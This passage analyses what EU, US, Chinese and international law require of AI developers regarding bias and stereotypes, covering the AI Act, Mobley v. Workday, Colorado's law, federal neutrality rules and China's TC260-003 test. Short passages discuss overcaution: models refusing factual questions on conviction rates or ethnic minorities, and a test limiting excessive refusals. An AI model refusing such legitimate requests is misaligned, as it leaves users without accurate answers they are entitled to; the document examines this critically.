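The most specific duty applies to systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and the ranking of emergency calls. Under Article 10, the provider of such a system must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on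 whom the system will be used.

| Provider of | Duty related to bias | Must it remove a stereotype from a chatbot's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document any methods for detecting bias and summarise the training content | No |
| A model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Assess and reduce systemic risks, which may include discrimination | Only as a way of reducing discrimination that counts as a systemic risk |
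| A high-risk system, such as a hiring tool (Article 10) | Examine the data for harmful bias and reduce it | No, unless the chatbot is itself a high-risk system |

Even Article 10 imposes only a duty of care. A developer whose hiring tool still makes some biased decisions can comply if they took appropriate measures and can justify the remaining risk.

### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how a provider should identify systemic risks. Thirteen independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice in a process with more than 1,400 participants. The Code is voluntary and adds no duties to the Act. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, and others must demonstrate compliance in another way.

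The first draft already divided risks into two groups. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that the third draft, from March 2025, renamed the second group from "additional" to "optional" risks. This group included discrimination. Providers had to consider these risks where reasonably foreseeable, but had to assess them further only if they judged them "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

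CDT, a digital rights organisation, objected to this reading of the Act in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the most capable models spread existing harms through their reach, even when no new ability causes those harms. It also cited the finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English.

The argument from dialect is fairly weak, because that research tested old models, and small models stereotype too. Reach is a better argument, since companies build the most capable models into many products. However, the Act's definition first requires that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and then gives reach as a reason the risk is significant. The drafters' reading therefore fits the definition, although it is hard to reconcile with Recital 110.

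The drafters also argued that other laws deal with discrimination better. CDT replied that these laws leave gaps. Many products built on a powerful model are not high-risk, so Article 10 does not apply to them. The maker of a high-risk product must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information, so it may not have to address a bias in the underlying model. CDT added that the draft did not require developers to share their documentation of bias detection with companies that build on their models.

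5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories (2025) made similar objections in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. They pointed out that Google and Meta had left bias and discrimination out of their own frameworks for managing risks from advanced models. So an optional category would probably change little at these companies. They also noted that politicians who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the member states had sent their own protest on 25 March.

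The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires signatories to treat four risks as systemic in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, but it is no longer merely an optional consideration. When signatories list other possible systemic risks, they must draw on examples that include risks to non-discrimination, and take into account what they know about similar models and past incidents. A separate list of possible sources of systemic risk includes "discriminatory bias".

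Each risk on a signatory's list then has to meet three conditions to count as systemic. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. A stereotype in a widely used model can easily meet the last condition. But a provider could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker models also produce stereotypes, and not assess it further.

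The Code imposes much more demanding duties if the provider classifies discrimination as a systemic risk. The provider must then describe how the harm could occur, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must reduce the risk and assess it again before placing the model on the market. The provider's first classification therefore matters a great deal, although the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can challenge it.

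Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The amendments of July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late establishment of technical standards and national authorities, which made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected.

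If a company lawfully places a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the tool's design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a biased tool released in November 2027 without Article 10 ever applying to it. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Replacing the foundation model inside a tool would probably be a significant change, but the regulation does not settle this.

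The amendments also strengthen the position of companies that build high-risk tools on someone else's model. According to the text of the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the supplier of a model and the maker of a high-risk tool must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. This applies even to general-purpose models released under an open-source licence. A supplier that breaks the rule can now be fined. The duty starts in December 2027 and partly fills the gap that CDT identified, because a recruitment firm could ask for the developer's bias tests.

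If a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, for example by converting a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the original provider normally has to cooperate with that company. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should convert its system into a high-risk one. A ban in the terms of use can therefore reduce a provider's legal duties, even if customers ignore it.

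### Testing for ethnic bias under Article 4a

A developer needs to know people's ethnic origin to measure ethnic bias in real decisions. EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of this information because it is special category data, which the law protects most strictly. Gender is not in this category, so a developer can compare results for women and men under the ordinary rules.

Before the amendments, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special category data to correct bias. The new Article 4a, which already applies, extends this permission to the companies that use those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A chatbot developer can now use such data to correct bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. However, the article "does not create any obligation"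 for this wider group to look for bias.

A developer can test whether its chatbot gives different safety advice about Algerians and Italians by writing matched prompts about invented people, which involve no personal data. Article 4a would not allow it to use real people's ethnic origin for this test, because the first condition is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot serve the purpose effectively.

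A hiring tool can present a harder problem. Its maker could start by swapping the names on invented applications, but this would miss bias that depends on applicants' dialect, school or languages. If the maker can show that invented applications do not reproduce these clues well enough, it may have a case for using real applicants' ethnic origin. It would then have to meet the remaining conditions:

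- It must limit any other use of the data and protect it with current security methods, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised staff may see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company must document their access.
- It must not pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
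- Its records must explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on sharing causes the most practical difficulty. Suppose the tool selects 50% of other applicants but only 45% of those of North African origin, who make up 5% of the total. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, the company would need about 16,000 applicants, including about 800 of North African origin. Few employers have that many. They could not simply give the software firm a file listing each applicant's ethnic origin, but each employer could count its own selections by origin and share anonymous totals. A company that rents a closed model could keep ethnic data on its own computers and send the model only the applications, although their text may reveal a person's origin.

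The duty to delete the data makes tests harder to repeat. If the developer of the underlying model releases a new version after the tool's maker has corrected a bias, the maker may have to collect the data again to test it. Applicants may also refuse, since Article 4a allows companies to process the data but does not require anyone to provide it.

The national data protection authorities, acting through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on the Commission's original proposal in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026). They supported the wider permission in principle, because undetected bias can harm more people than the testing does, but warned that companies could abuse a loosely worded exception.

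Lawmakers adopted several of the authorities' recommendations. The Commission had proposed to allow processing that was "necessary", but the authorities asked for "strictly necessary". According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament both insisted on the stricter standard. The authorities also asked for examples of systems outside the high-risk list that would justify such processing, and the final text mentions tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. They found it unclear whether the proposal created a duty to look for bias, and the final text states that the wider permission creates no such duty.

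The EDPB and EDPS also wanted to limit the permission for ordinary systems to cases where the risk of harm was sufficiently serious. The final article requires a likely negative effect on fundamental rights but sets no separate level of seriousness, so a chatbot developer could argue that it needs ethnic data to study a fairly small difference in tone. The requirement of strict necessity should rule out many such projects, but much will depend on how the authorities apply it.

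### What the equality directives cover

EU equality directives require member states to ban discrimination in their national laws. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers racial and ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection, and the supply of goods and services, including housing. A 2006 directive covers sex discrimination in employment, and a 2004 directive covers it in goods and services.

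These laws apply whether a person or a model makes the decision, so an employer cannot defend rejecting a qualified woman by blaming its software. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. A test in which the employer's tool scored the same application lower under a woman's name could help provide such facts, but it is hard for her to get access to the tool. In the Meister case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information.

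The duty not to discriminate falls mainly on whoever makes the decision or provides the service. The developer of the model usually does neither, so a rejected job applicant would normally sue the employer, which might then try to recover its losses from its suppliers. The developer faces more legal risk when it serves the public directly. If its chatbot gave paying users with Algerian names worse help than other users, those users could argue that the developer had discriminated in the supply of a service.

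A stereotyped portrayal alone is much harder to challenge. The 2004 directive on goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising. The Race Equality Directive has no such exclusion, but it applies only in certain areas, such as work and housing. An image generator that draws every nurse as a woman, or a model that writes a story about a Roma thief, has not by doing so refused anyone a job or a flat.

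The Court came closest to treating words alone as discrimination in the 2008 Feryn case. A director of a Belgian company that installed garage doors had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court found direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward, since the statement was likely to deter people from applying. A letting agency would be in a similar position if its chatbot told users that the agency did not rent to Roma people. But the ruling probably does not apply to a general chatbot that describes Roma people as dangerous, because that description is not a statement about whom the provider will hire or serve.

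The Race Equality Directive also does not cover different treatment based on nationality. In the Jyske Finans case of 2017, a Danish lender had asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because of his country of birth. The Court ruled that a person's country of birth was not enough to establish their ethnic origin, and found no ethnic discrimination. A company whose chatbot singled out Algerians could argue that the chatbot treated them differently because of nationality, not ethnicity, although a court might see nationality as a cover for ethnicity. This argument would not help if the prompt mentioned Roma people or Arabs.

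### An answer that links a nationality with danger

Google could comply fully with Article 53 and still show a woman the police number because she is alone with an Algerian. Article 55 would matter only if such answers were part of a pattern that counted as a systemic risk. Article 10 would not apply, because search summaries are not on the high-risk list. If an emergency service used the same model to decide which calls to answer first, the system would be high-risk, and its provider would have to examine the data for this kind of bias.

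The man in the example would also struggle to bring an equality claim, because he did not ask Google for a service and the answer did not refuse him one. A separate EU law from 2008 requires member states to punish intentional public incitement to hatred or violence against groups defined by national or ethnic origin, among other characteristics. Advice to call the police in an emergency is unlikely to count as such incitement.

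The most promising route is the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms and search engines. It requires providers of the largest search engines, including Google, to assess at least once a year how their services could harm fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. This duty applies whether or not the harm is specific to advanced AI. The July 2026 amendments make these assessments the starting point for examining AI systems built into these search engines, and give the AI Office exclusive power to enforce the AI Act against such systems.

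The Commission could therefore ask whether Google had compared AI Overviews' answers about different nationalities, and what it had done about the differences. The law does not guarantee a thorough comparison. CDT cited an early review of the first reports under the Digital Services Act, which found that companies had concentrated on risks from users' content and neglected risks from the design of their own services.

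The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose fines, but only to enforce duties in the AI Act. National equality bodies can obtain documents kept under the Act through the authority that supervises the system, if they need them for their work. Neither power creates a duty to correct a demeaning answer. A separate chatbot that gave the same answer would have to undergo the yearly assessment only if the Commission had designated it as a very large platform or search engine, which requires an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

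## Developer duties in the United States, China and international agreements

No federal statute in the United States requires a developer to look for stereotypes in its model. American civil rights law bans discrimination in certain decisions, such as hiring, and a lawsuit in California is testing whether the ban also applies to the company that supplies the software. As written, Chinese rules go further by requiring chatbot providers to prevent discrimination, and they are accompanied by a standard test. International agreements place duties on governments, and several are only recommendations.

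### Employers under American civil rights law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which resembles indirect discrimination in EU law. To prove disparate impact, an applicant must show that a particular practice, such as a screening tool, rejects one group much more often than another. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The employer remains responsible when software makes the decision.

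Title VII also limits how a company may correct a biased tool. Since 1991 it has banned employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different pass marks, on the basis of race or sex. A court might not regard every résumé score as a test. Still, if a tool ranks women too low, its supplier would be safer removing the criterion that causes the gap than adding points to every woman's score.

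The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its guidance on hiring algorithms in January 2025. That April, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) points out that none of this changed the text of Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue. They will have less help from federal agencies, though, and a single applicant rarely has the statistics needed to prove that a tool disadvantages a group.

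### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using screening tools from the software firm Workday and was rejected every time. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which supports his claim that no person had read the application. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

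Workday replied that it sells software and is not an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main part of the case to continue. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relies on Title VII's definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of one. If employers hand over a traditional task such as rejecting applicants, the company that performs it can be liable as their agent, whether a person or a program does the work. The EEOC had supported Mobley in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), nine months before it withdrew its guidance.

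Lin tested Workday's position by imagining a supplier that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers do not know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and if the supplier could not be liable either, nobody would be liable. Workday's best counterargument is that an agent normally works under the control of the person who appointed it, and employers cannot see how Workday's tools reach their results. Chang answers that a right of control is enough, even if seldom used, and that employers keep this right because they can change the settings, overrule a recommendation or end the contract.

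That answer is reasonable, but customers have similar powers over almost any business software, so a supplier's liability has to depend on how much its software contributes to the decision. Chang would hold a supplier liable if its product scores and recommends applicants, but not if it only stores their files.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability proceed. In May 2025 she allowed applicants across the country to join the age claim. This could make it the largest case of its kind, since Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. The race claim is not part of this nationwide group. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held.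 The district court disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a June 2026 order in which Lin refused to dismiss the claims that Mobley and three other applicants had brought under California law. She accepted that the law could apply to applicants outside California because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Many large AI developers are also based in California, so her reasoning could affect them too. But none of these orders decides whether Workday's tools discriminated, and a trial court's reading of Title VII does not bind other courts.

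A victory for Mobley would not automatically make the developer of a foundation model liable. If a recruitment firm builds its product on another company's general-purpose model, employers delegate the screening to the recruitment firm, and the model's developer may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring. Under Lin's reasoning, the recruitment firm would be the natural defendant. A developer that sold its own hiring tool would be more likely to be liable.

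### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado came closest to giving American developers a general duty of care against bias. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers delayed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

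President Trump singled out Colorado's Act in an order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Secretary of Commerce to identify laws that require models to change "truthful outputs", and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws. States with laws that the Secretary lists as onerous could lose some broadband funding. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so Colorado's Act remained law.

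The objection about false results is stronger for some systems than for others. A lender's model predicts whether people will repay, and forcing its scores to be equal across groups could make the predictions less accurate. However, a recommendation to interview one applicant instead of another is not true or false in the way an employment statistic is. The Act also defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, which appears to have allowed accurate criteria that a business can justify.

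Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, and the Justice Department joined its side on 24 April 2026. LawFuel reports that this was the federal government's first attempt to have a court strike down a state AI law. The department argued mainly that the Act's special treatment of efforts to increase diversity unconstitutionally classified people by their characteristics. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. Colorado's legislature then replaced the Act by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, and the governor signed the new law on 14 May.

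The 2024 Act therefore never took effect. The new law removes several of its obligations, including the duty of care on developers and deployers (Ropes & Gray, 2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, requires documentation and transparency, and gives the people affected certain rights. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. As of December 2026, neither law is in force. The new one is due to start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

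### The federal neutrality rules

The federal government does impose one set of rules about bias on developers, through its purchases. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that Trump signed on 23 July, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

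The order presents diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main threat to accuracy, and its first example is clearly Gemini's pictures of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Oddly, the binding part covers language models but not image generators. In its instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office asks them to apply similar documentation requirements to image tools where practicable.

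Under Vought's instructions, every supplier of a language model must provide its acceptable use rules, a summary such as a system card, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for the supplier's system prompts, the methods and results of its bias tests, and details of any changes it made to comply with foreign regulations. A developer that altered its model to satisfy EU or Chinese rules might have to tell an American agency, but the instructions do not forbid such changes.

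Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy, for example, acted on the principles in *AL 2026-05* (2026), a letter of 8 May. If a supplier refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for the cost of removing the model. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. Hickok (2026) criticises them for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for requiring little scrutiny of existing contracts.

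The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since softened its own contract terms. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare the first two drafts, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final version:

| Version | Effort required of the contractor | What the model had to do |
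|---|---|---|
| Draft, March 2026 | Commercial efforts | Follow the two principles; DEI named as a forbidden "dogma" |
| Draft, June 2026 | Ensure compliance | Follow the two principles; DEI no longer named |
| Final, effective 19 October 2026 | Reasonable efforts | Prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty |

The final clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements, but the government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend it at any time. A contractor must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the output. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor pays no more than 25% of the affected order's value towards the removal costs.

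These terms apply when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is an important feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, and agencies must follow Vought's instructions in the meantime. A supplier may therefore still find the original neutrality wording in contracts with other agencies.

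### Where fairness and neutrality conflict

The July order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". A developer would be at risk under the order if it secretly instructed its model to make half of all chief executives women in stories written for a federal agency. Even if the developer called this correcting a stereotype, the agency could call it an ideological judgement hidden from the user. The order does not specify what share of the characters should be women.

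The same description also lists "discrimination on the basis of race or sex". A hiring model that favours Black or female applicants, as several recent models did in audits, could breach both the neutrality principle and Title VII. Testing whether the model's results change when only the name on an application changes would help a supplier comply with both.

Most of the corrections people asked for after the Google searches of August 2026 raise no conflict between accuracy and reducing stereotypes. An answer that treats a man's nationality as evidence of an emergency is inaccurate as well as demeaning. If a model shows 5 women among 100 chief executives when women hold 30 of every 100 such jobs, a developer can also make its images or stories more accurate by reducing the stereotype.

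Questions about uncomfortable statistics are harder. If an official asks for conviction rates by nationality, a model that refuses because the answer might encourage a stereotype would fail the truth-seeking principle. The model can instead give the figures and explain their limits, such as age differences between the groups or differences in how often the police stop them. This is more accurate than giving the figures alone and less likely to mislead readers about individuals.

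Disclosure resolves much of the conflict for requests with no factual answer, because the neutrality principle permits judgements that are "readily accessible to the end user". A developer could publish its default for pictures and stories about occupations and let the agency change it. A hidden default would be harder to defend, whichever way it leaned.

Vought's instructions give pairs of prompts on political topics as their example of a bias test. A supplier with a limited testing budget may concentrate on these and neglect ethnic and gender stereotypes.

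### China's duty and its test

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been in force since 15 August 2023. They bind companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an interface that other firms build on. They do not cover a company that develops a model but does not offer it to that public.

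Article 4 of the Measures requires companies to take effective steps to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, build and improve models, and provide the service. The grounds it lists are ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. It names nationality and is not limited to areas such as work and housing, which makes it broader than the EU's equality directives in a way that matters for the Google searches. The Measures also ban content that promotes ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination, and require steps to make training data more accurate, objective and diverse.

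A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Users can complain to a regulator or to the provider, which must handle the complaint and report the result. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

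TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, turned these duties into a test. It lists 31 risks in five groups, one of which consists of eight named kinds of discrimination and a ninth category for any others. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but a provider that ignores it would have trouble showing that its service is ready for release.

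People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% of those items must be free of the listed risks. To test outputs, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each kind of discrimination. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

The 90% rule applies to the whole draw, not to each risk. If the bank has the minimum of 50 questions each on ethnic and sex discrimination, a model that failed all 100 but answered everything else acceptably would still pass, even if the draw included every one. The authorities might still keep such a model from the public, because they can run their own tests.

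The document also includes a test for excessive caution. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about ethnicity and gender, so a model cannot pass by avoiding those subjects altogether. But the list of risks begins with political content that the state considers a threat to national unity or the socialist system. A model can therefore pass while refusing to discuss how the state treats an ethnic minority, and such refusals can themselves be a representational harm.

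The test also checks items one at a time, as quality filters and human raters do, so it is better suited to finding insults than to detecting that the model always gives a certain job to one sex.

### What international agreements ask

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It asks companies and other "AI actors" to make all reasonable efforts to avoid reinforcing discriminatory or biased outcomes, and asks governments to ensure that AI systems do not carry over gender stereotypes. It also recommends an effective remedy for algorithmic discrimination. The Recommendation is not binding, and UNESCO can ask governments to report on their progress but cannot penalise a government or a company. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

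The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty's duties bind signatories only once they have ratified it and it is in force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

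A country that ratifies the convention must make sure that AI systems respect equality and the ban on discrimination in its existing law. It must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, such as the developer of a public chatbot, the country may apply the same duties or address the risks by other suitable means. It must also provide remedies when an AI system violates human rights. A conference of the member countries reviews how the convention is working, but the convention does not let individuals take a developer or a government to an international court.

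Two older United Nations treaties are more relevant to stereotypes because they address prejudice. The convention on racial discrimination, adopted in 1965, requires governments to prohibit racial discrimination by any person or organisation, to punish the spread of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, and to combat prejudice through education and information. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women requires governments to take suitable measures against prejudices and customs based on "stereotyped roles for men and women". Both treaties bind the governments that have ratified them. The United States has ratified the first, with a reservation protecting free speech, but not the second. China has ratified both.

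Committees of independent experts monitor these treaties and publish recommendations on how to interpret them. In General Recommendation No. 36 (2020), which concerns profiling by the police, the committee on racial discrimination asks governments to encourage companies to assess the human rights effects of their systems, reduce the harm and report on what they did. It also asks companies to select training data and design models in ways that prevent discriminatory results, and to accept independent audits. These requests are not binding. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) apply to every company and call for similar checks, also without penalties.

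### A remedy for someone who was denied nothing

Suppose a man of Algerian origin reads that a woman alone with an Algerian should call the police. He has not lost a job, a flat or access to a service. The options he would have against the developer are limited everywhere:

| Law | Where he could complain | Compensation from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A regulator, if the answer came from a very large search engine or platform | Unlikely |
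| United States | No body with a clear duty to act | Almost certainly not |
| China | The provider, or a regulator that can order a correction | Unlikely unless the answer identifies him |
| UN treaties | A committee, if his government accepts individual complaints | No |

American law offers the least protection to a person whom a model portrays in a demeaning way. Title VII covers only employment, and the July 2025 executive order creates no right that he could enforce in court. Defamation law requires a false statement about an identifiable person, and courts rarely accept that a statement about millions of people refers to any one of them. Even a named person can lose, as the radio host Mark Walters did in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement, but a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that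 the chatbot could make mistakes. The First Amendment would also make it difficult for Congress to create a general right to sue over demeaning portrayals.

A serious argument for this restraint is that if every member of a demeaned group could sue, one answer might produce millions of claims, and developers would probably respond by making their models refuse to discuss ethnicity at all. This argument applies much less to a right to have a specific answer reviewed and corrected, which would not require anyone to calculate damages.

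China comes closest to offering such a right, since the provider must deal with the complaint and a regulator can order it to change the model. But the regulator also decides which complaints deserve action, and a person who criticises official policy towards a minority is unlikely to get much help. Since 2023, public prosecutors have also been able to sue over content that demeans women in the mass media or by other means, if it harms the public interest, though women do not control whether prosecutors sue. A chatbot's answers could plausibly fall under "other means".

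In the EU, a regulator could make a large search engine examine the pattern behind the answer, but the man would have no dependable claim of his own. If he lives in France, he could also complain to the UN committee on racial discrimination, because France allows individuals to do so, but he would first have to pursue his case through the French courts. The committee could then find that France had failed to protect him and recommend a remedy, but it could not order Google to pay him or change the answer.
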